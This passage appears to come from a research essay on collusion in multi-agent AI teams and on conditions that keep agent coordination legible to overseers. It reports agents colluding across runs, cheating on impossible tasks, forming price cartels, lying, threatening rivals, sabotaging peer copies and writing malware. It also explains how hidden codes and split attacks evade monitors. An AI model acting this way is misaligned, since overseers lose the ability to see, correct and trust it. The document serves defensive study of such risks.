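For example, suppose collusion between agents from separate runs rose from 5% to 30% in the group that practised with unfamiliar partners, and from 5% to 10% in the group that practised alone. The effect of practising with unfamiliar partners would be 20 percentage points. Training would have increased the agents' ability to collude if titles matched more often but agents posted no more than before, and their willingness if they posted more despite the rule. If the argument for concern is right, collusion between separate runs should rise. The opposing argument implies that an overseer would foresee most of the additional meetings, so the experimenters would also have to compare how many the overseer missed.

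The number of games would limit how small an effect the experiment could detect. When Tan and colleagues ran 100 games with Qwen3-8B, the 95% interval for the collusion rate was about 13 percentage points wide with pairs and about 8 points wide with 16 copies. Neither interval accounts for differences between training runs, so running more games could not make up for training each group only once.

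## Which conditions keep coordination useful to the overseer?

Firms already run teams of agents and have to decide how to set them up, so they can't wait for an experiment on compatibility training. Six conditions should help keep the agents' coordination useful to the overseer. The table rates the evidence for each condition and gives its main drawback.

| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
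|---|---|---|
| Goals that reward helping the overseer | Moderate, but some models don't respond | Independent inspection of the work |
| Conventions the overseer can read | Weak, mostly from games with nothing to hide | Slower communication |
| Limits on shared places to write | Clear where collusion needs messages, poor where it doesn't | Duplicate work and lost information |
| Different models in roles that check one another | Moderate for small groups | A second model to buy and test |
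| Training to respect limits | Moderate, from a few tasks | Agents may reject useful help |
| Stopping bad precedents early | Fairly strong in programming tasks | Constant monitoring and false alarms |

### Goals that reward helping the overseer

The overseer's losses affect what agents learn only if the designer puts them into the reward. Take the two copies that review a software change. Each gets 2 if both pass it, 1 if both hold it for a person to check, and 0 if they disagree. Suppose the firm inspects a share a of the changes that pass and deducts a fine F from each copy's reward for every fault it finds. If the copies can see that a change is faulty, passing it together is worth

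2 − aF

to each of them. When the firm inspects one change in ten, any fine above 10 makes holding the change the better outcome for both copies. But a copy that holds while the other passes still gets 0, so the habit of passing can survive until the fine exceeds 20. Between 10 and 20, the copies would gain by switching together, but neither would gain by switching alone. The fine also works only if someone other than the copies does the inspecting.

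Incentives affect how willing some models are to collude, as Zeng and Rudzicz found when they removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. OpenAI's July agents were mostly stuck on impossible tasks, so giving full marks for correctly reporting that a task was impossible might have removed much of their motive. Telling agents to report such tasks is not enough, since Vaid's agents were told to and many still cheated.

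Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that every way of rewarding a team has hazards. If agents share all rewards, they may learn to defer to the group. If each agent earns a reward for its own contribution, it has reason to exaggerate its work or hide it from teammates. Adding an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because agents have reason to do it more subtly or hide it together as long as it earns a high reward.

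Giving agents opposed goals to prevent collusion can lead to conflict instead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of three copies of a model had to convert the same program into a different language, and none initially knew about the others. The copies disabled one another's accounts and wrote self-replicating malware. The newest model tested, Claude Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

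### Conventions the overseer can read

An overseer can check an exchange more easily if its meaning follows from the task or from a text that the overseer also has. This restriction slows the team down. Similarly, in the repeated cat-and-dog game, a team that always shows the animal earns less than one that builds a code for the light.

Training can also unintentionally make messages harder to read. Anderson points out that agents under pressure to finish in few turns and few words have reason to write more compactly.

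An overseer could let agents use shorthand if they define each new term before using it. Someone would then have to check the definitions, because the agents might leave something out. One way to check is to give the definitions and the messages to an agent from outside the team and see whether it acts on the messages as the intended reader does.

### Limits on shared places to write

In the wiki quiz, copies could pass on answers only because they had a page to write on. An overseer can remove such pages, but agents may also be able to pass information through the tools they need for their work. Anderson reports that instances of Mythos 5, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

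Agents can collude without exchanging messages. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents read the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

Cutting communication also hampers legitimate teams. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a forum where they could share ideas. The agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. But the separate agents were told to search the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.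 The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forum, because the team could also choose where to search.

The harm was clearer in another experiment, where agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117.

An overseer can instead provide an official channel and control what passes through it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic did this with 1,000 agents that had to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach only the model, a shared code repository and a shared database, all through a gateway. The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. One lead agent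 assigned work to the other 999. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed every action.

The agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier project, with a researcher and dozens of agents, took 11 days and used three times as many output tokens. The new team had some help from that project, including 47 of its proved lemmas. The earlier project's first attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done, which shows why the researchers kept a shared channel.

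This is good evidence that a tightly bounded team can do difficult work, but weaker evidence that the boundaries prevent collusion. These agents had a task they could finish and a permitted way to help each other, so they had less reason than the July agents to look for another channel. A single success also can't show how much each control contributed.

The gateway also lets an overseer see the whole team in one place. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) observes that collusion thrives when outside monitoring is weak or fragmented. Monitoring is fragmented when it reads one agent's log at a time. In 2025, a hacking group got past Anthropic's monitoring by using Claude to split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to different agents.

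### Different models in roles that check one another

Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a copy is a poor reviewer even without collusion. In an early version of one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each overlook 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of faults get past both, but if the reviewer overlooks 70% of the faults the writer overlooked, 7% do. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family.

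Different models also have different default choices, which makes silent coordination harder. Mixing two models *within* a role helps little in a large swarm, since each model's copies can still find one another, as they did in the wiki quiz. Assigning each model to a different role is more promising, because an exchange then requires different models to make matching choices.

The page titles that Tan and colleagues recorded in the first round allow a rough estimate of how many seekers can find an answer. Suppose the seekers are all Qwen3-8B, the copies that hold answers are all Gemma 3 27B, and every Gemma copy posts its answer. Gemma used only two titles, and Qwen chose one of them 15% of the time, so no more than 15% of the seekers can find an answer, however many Gemma copies there are.

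The result is very different if the roles change places. Qwen's copies used many titles, including both of Gemma's, so with enough Qwen holders one of them is likely to post where a Gemma seeker looks. With h holders, a Gemma seeker finds an answer with probability

0.764 × (1 − 0.965^h) + 0.236 × (1 − 0.884^h)

Here 0.764 and 0.236 are the shares of Gemma's choices that went to each title, and 0.965 and 0.884 are the probabilities that a Qwen copy does not use that title. The result is 5% with one holder, 34% with eight and 92% with 64. A test with one copy of each model would give 5% in both directions, so it would not show the difference.

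The models in Chirra and colleagues' tests coordinated well across families when asked to, and this ability could erode the protection further. An overseer who relies on models having different defaults would have to recheck how closely those defaults match whenever either model changes. Different models also overlook different faults, and this benefit may last longer because it doesn't depend on the models being bad at predicting each other. But the reviewer must be good enough to find the faults. If the only alternative family is much weaker, the loss in accuracy may outweigh the gain in independence.

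### Training to respect limits

Some models already distinguish permitted from forbidden cooperation, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the wiki quiz, and the training in *PROVE* made agents review their peers more strictly. Tan and colleagues suggest training models further to follow a rule, or making copies' default titles differ. Making the titles differ would also hinder copies that the overseer wants to work together.

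Training agents to resist bad influences from their peers can have side effects. Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and taught it to resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that Claude then lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated market called Vending-Bench Arena. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. Anderson also worries that people will find it harder to correct agents that hold their goals more firmly.

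Agents that distrust their peers may also ignore good information. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. Each agent knew some facts that the others didn't, and the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups that failed did so because agents did not mention what only they knew, or because the others did not give it enough weight. Training agents to discount a lone dissenter would worsen this problem.

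A firm can't rely on testing each agent separately, either. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that individually accept correction can form a group that does not.

### Stopping bad precedents early

Vaid's experiments give the best evidence for acting early, since honest warnings worked less well once agents had seen a cheat accepted. Some agents also copied rejected cheats, so an overseer should hide the cheat from agents and keep a copy for investigators.

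Overseers may have little time to act. The main message board of July 2026 filled up within hours, so a daily review would have come too late. But automatic intervention will sometimes stop honest work, and deleting a shared record also removes notes that the team needs. A firm could reduce both problems by pausing only the affected part of the record until someone has checked it.

It is unclear how hard it is to stop such spread. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent. However, Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. Incomplete clean-ups could also favour the groups that hide best or try again most persistently. This is speculative, although OpenAI's agents did start leaving messages again after the company erased the old ones.

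### Testing pairs before a large deployment

An overseer can test two copies with little compute before running hundreds. In the wiki quiz, behaviour in pairs predicted the collusion rates of small swarms well, but the median prediction error grew to 7 percentage points with 64 and 128 copies.

A clean result in pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen3-32B never colluded in pairs but did so in larger swarms. Suppose a holder leaves an answer where a seeker will look only once in 200 cases. With 64 independent holders, the seeker finds an answer with probability

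1 − 0.995⁶⁴ = 0.27

Pair tests should therefore record how often a copy posts something forbidden, even if nobody reads the post. They should also include pages like those the copies will see in deployment, since planting such a page changed how often Gemma's copies posted. This takes little effort if the overseer has a realistic page to plant, but one may not exist yet for a new kind of task.

### Adding the overseer to cross-play

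An overseer can test whether a person watching the agents could follow what they are doing by having a third party take one agent's place in cross-play and act on the team's messages. The third party can be a person or a separate monitoring system, with only the information that the real overseer will have. Ordinary cross-play doesn't show whether a person could follow the agents, because agents from different developers may share habits that the person lacks.

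The table gives invented scores out of 100 for two teams.

| Partner | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | 95 | 95 |
| An agent from another developer | 90 | 90 |
| The overseer's stand-in | 86 | 35 |

The first two rows don't distinguish these teams. The last row suggests that Team B relies on something other agents know and the overseer does not. But a slow or careless stand-in would also score 35, so before drawing that conclusion, the experimenters would have to check that the stand-in can do the task when given plain instructions.

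This test measures whether the overseer can follow the team's conventions. Finding out whether the agents would use those conventions to break a rule requires a separate test with a forbidden exchange, such as the wiki quiz.

### Comparing a partner with an outsider

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, compares how two agents react when an experimenter rewords a message but keeps its meaning. One is the suspected partner. The other is an uninvolved agent in the same position, without the partner's private instructions or notes. If the partner's action depends on a hidden code in the wording, rewording the message should change what the partner does but not what the outsider does. The measure is

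gap = change in the partner's action − change in the outsider's action

Each change lies between 0 and 1. If a partner cut its price 80% of the time after the original message and 20% of the time after the reworded one, and otherwise kept it the same, its change would be 0.6. If the outsider cut its price equally often after both messages, the gap would also be 0.6.

Denamganaï tested the measure in simulated markets with three sellers, two of which had a private arrangement in every condition except the first. A language model also read all the sellers' messages and judged whether there was collusion.

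| Condition | Gap | Markets the message reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and hidden code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Hidden code and stated intention | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted | 9 of 10 |

The gap clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. The message reader flagged nearly all the markets, but it flagged none when given only the sender's messages.

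These results come from one model in one kind of market. The sender followed a script and the partner was told to use the code, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent one. The colluders didn't know about the test or adapt to it. The measure can't detect a code that depends on *what* a message says, or agents that collude because of a shared reward and send only neutral messages. A legitimate shorthand could also produce a gap, so an overseer would still have to find out what the code was for.

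The measure is least useful for the kind of coordination that Tan and colleagues found between copies, because the outsider was a fresh instance of the partner's own model. If a convention comes from their shared weights, both agents may understand it, and the gap shrinks. Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider from another developer, whose different weights could expose such a convention.

### What researchers should publish

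Research on coordination with strangers is *dual-use*, meaning that it can help or harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation applies the term to nearly every ability that gives an agent influence over others. In its course, the Foundation recommends *differential technology development*, which means developing what promotes safety as early as possible while potentially delaying what adds risk. For example, the number of traffic deaths depends partly on whether seat belts arrive before or after fast cars. The Foundation acknowledges that people might not have foreseen the need for seat belts before the first accidents.

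In coordination research, this favours early work on collusion tests and on conventions that overseers can read. Methods that let agents form new conventions during play deserve more caution, because they make agents more compatible without making them easier to predict.

Clifton (2020) discusses the downsides of research on cooperation in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center works to prevent AI from causing vast amounts of suffering. Better knowledge of how to make commitments believable could help people keep peace agreements, but it could also make threats more effective. Simplified models of rational behaviour could also do harm, as some critics say they did in Cold War strategy. Clifton proposes studying these dangers rather than stopping the research. The Center has since described making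 powerful systems more cooperative as "robustly valuable" for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* offers two theoretical reasons for optimism about large, broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill. If everyone gets better at coercion, the effects may largely cancel out, whereas gains in cooperation add up. People also benefit when others learn to cooperate, so they have reason to spread the skill. But the gains aren't broadly distributed if a thousand copies of an agent get better at helping one another while their overseer gets no better at following what they do.

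There is still a strong case for publishing much of this work. High-entropy training requires little more than changing a number in a standard program, so other developers could easily rediscover it. Copies of current models also coordinate without any special training, and an overseer who doesn't know this can't prepare for it. Tan and colleagues released their code and all their game transcripts, so other researchers can run the same test on new models.

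The argument for restraint is that researchers can rarely take a publication back. Detailed accounts of collusion may end up in later models' training data. Anderson expects this to happen with the July incident and doubts that one case will have a large effect, but warns that repeated cases could strengthen the tendency to form colluding groups. Publishing a detection method also makes agents more likely to learn how to avoid it, which is a problem for any method that assumes they don't know about it.

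Researchers can share some findings widely and others with only a few people. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system that would, among other benefits, alert people who can use a new capability for defence. Coordination researchers could reasonably publish collusion rates, test designs and methods that make conventions easier to read. Working hidden codes, and prompts that reliably lead agents to invent them, could go first to the developers and testers who can act on them. The Foundation also advises researchers to consult safety-minded colleagues before starting risky work, while they can still change its direction.

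Other-play and most of its successors are already public, but laboratories can still decide whether to publish new training methods that teach language-model agents to form conventions with strangers. A laboratory that develops such a method could test agents for collusion before and after training, and publish the results with the method.
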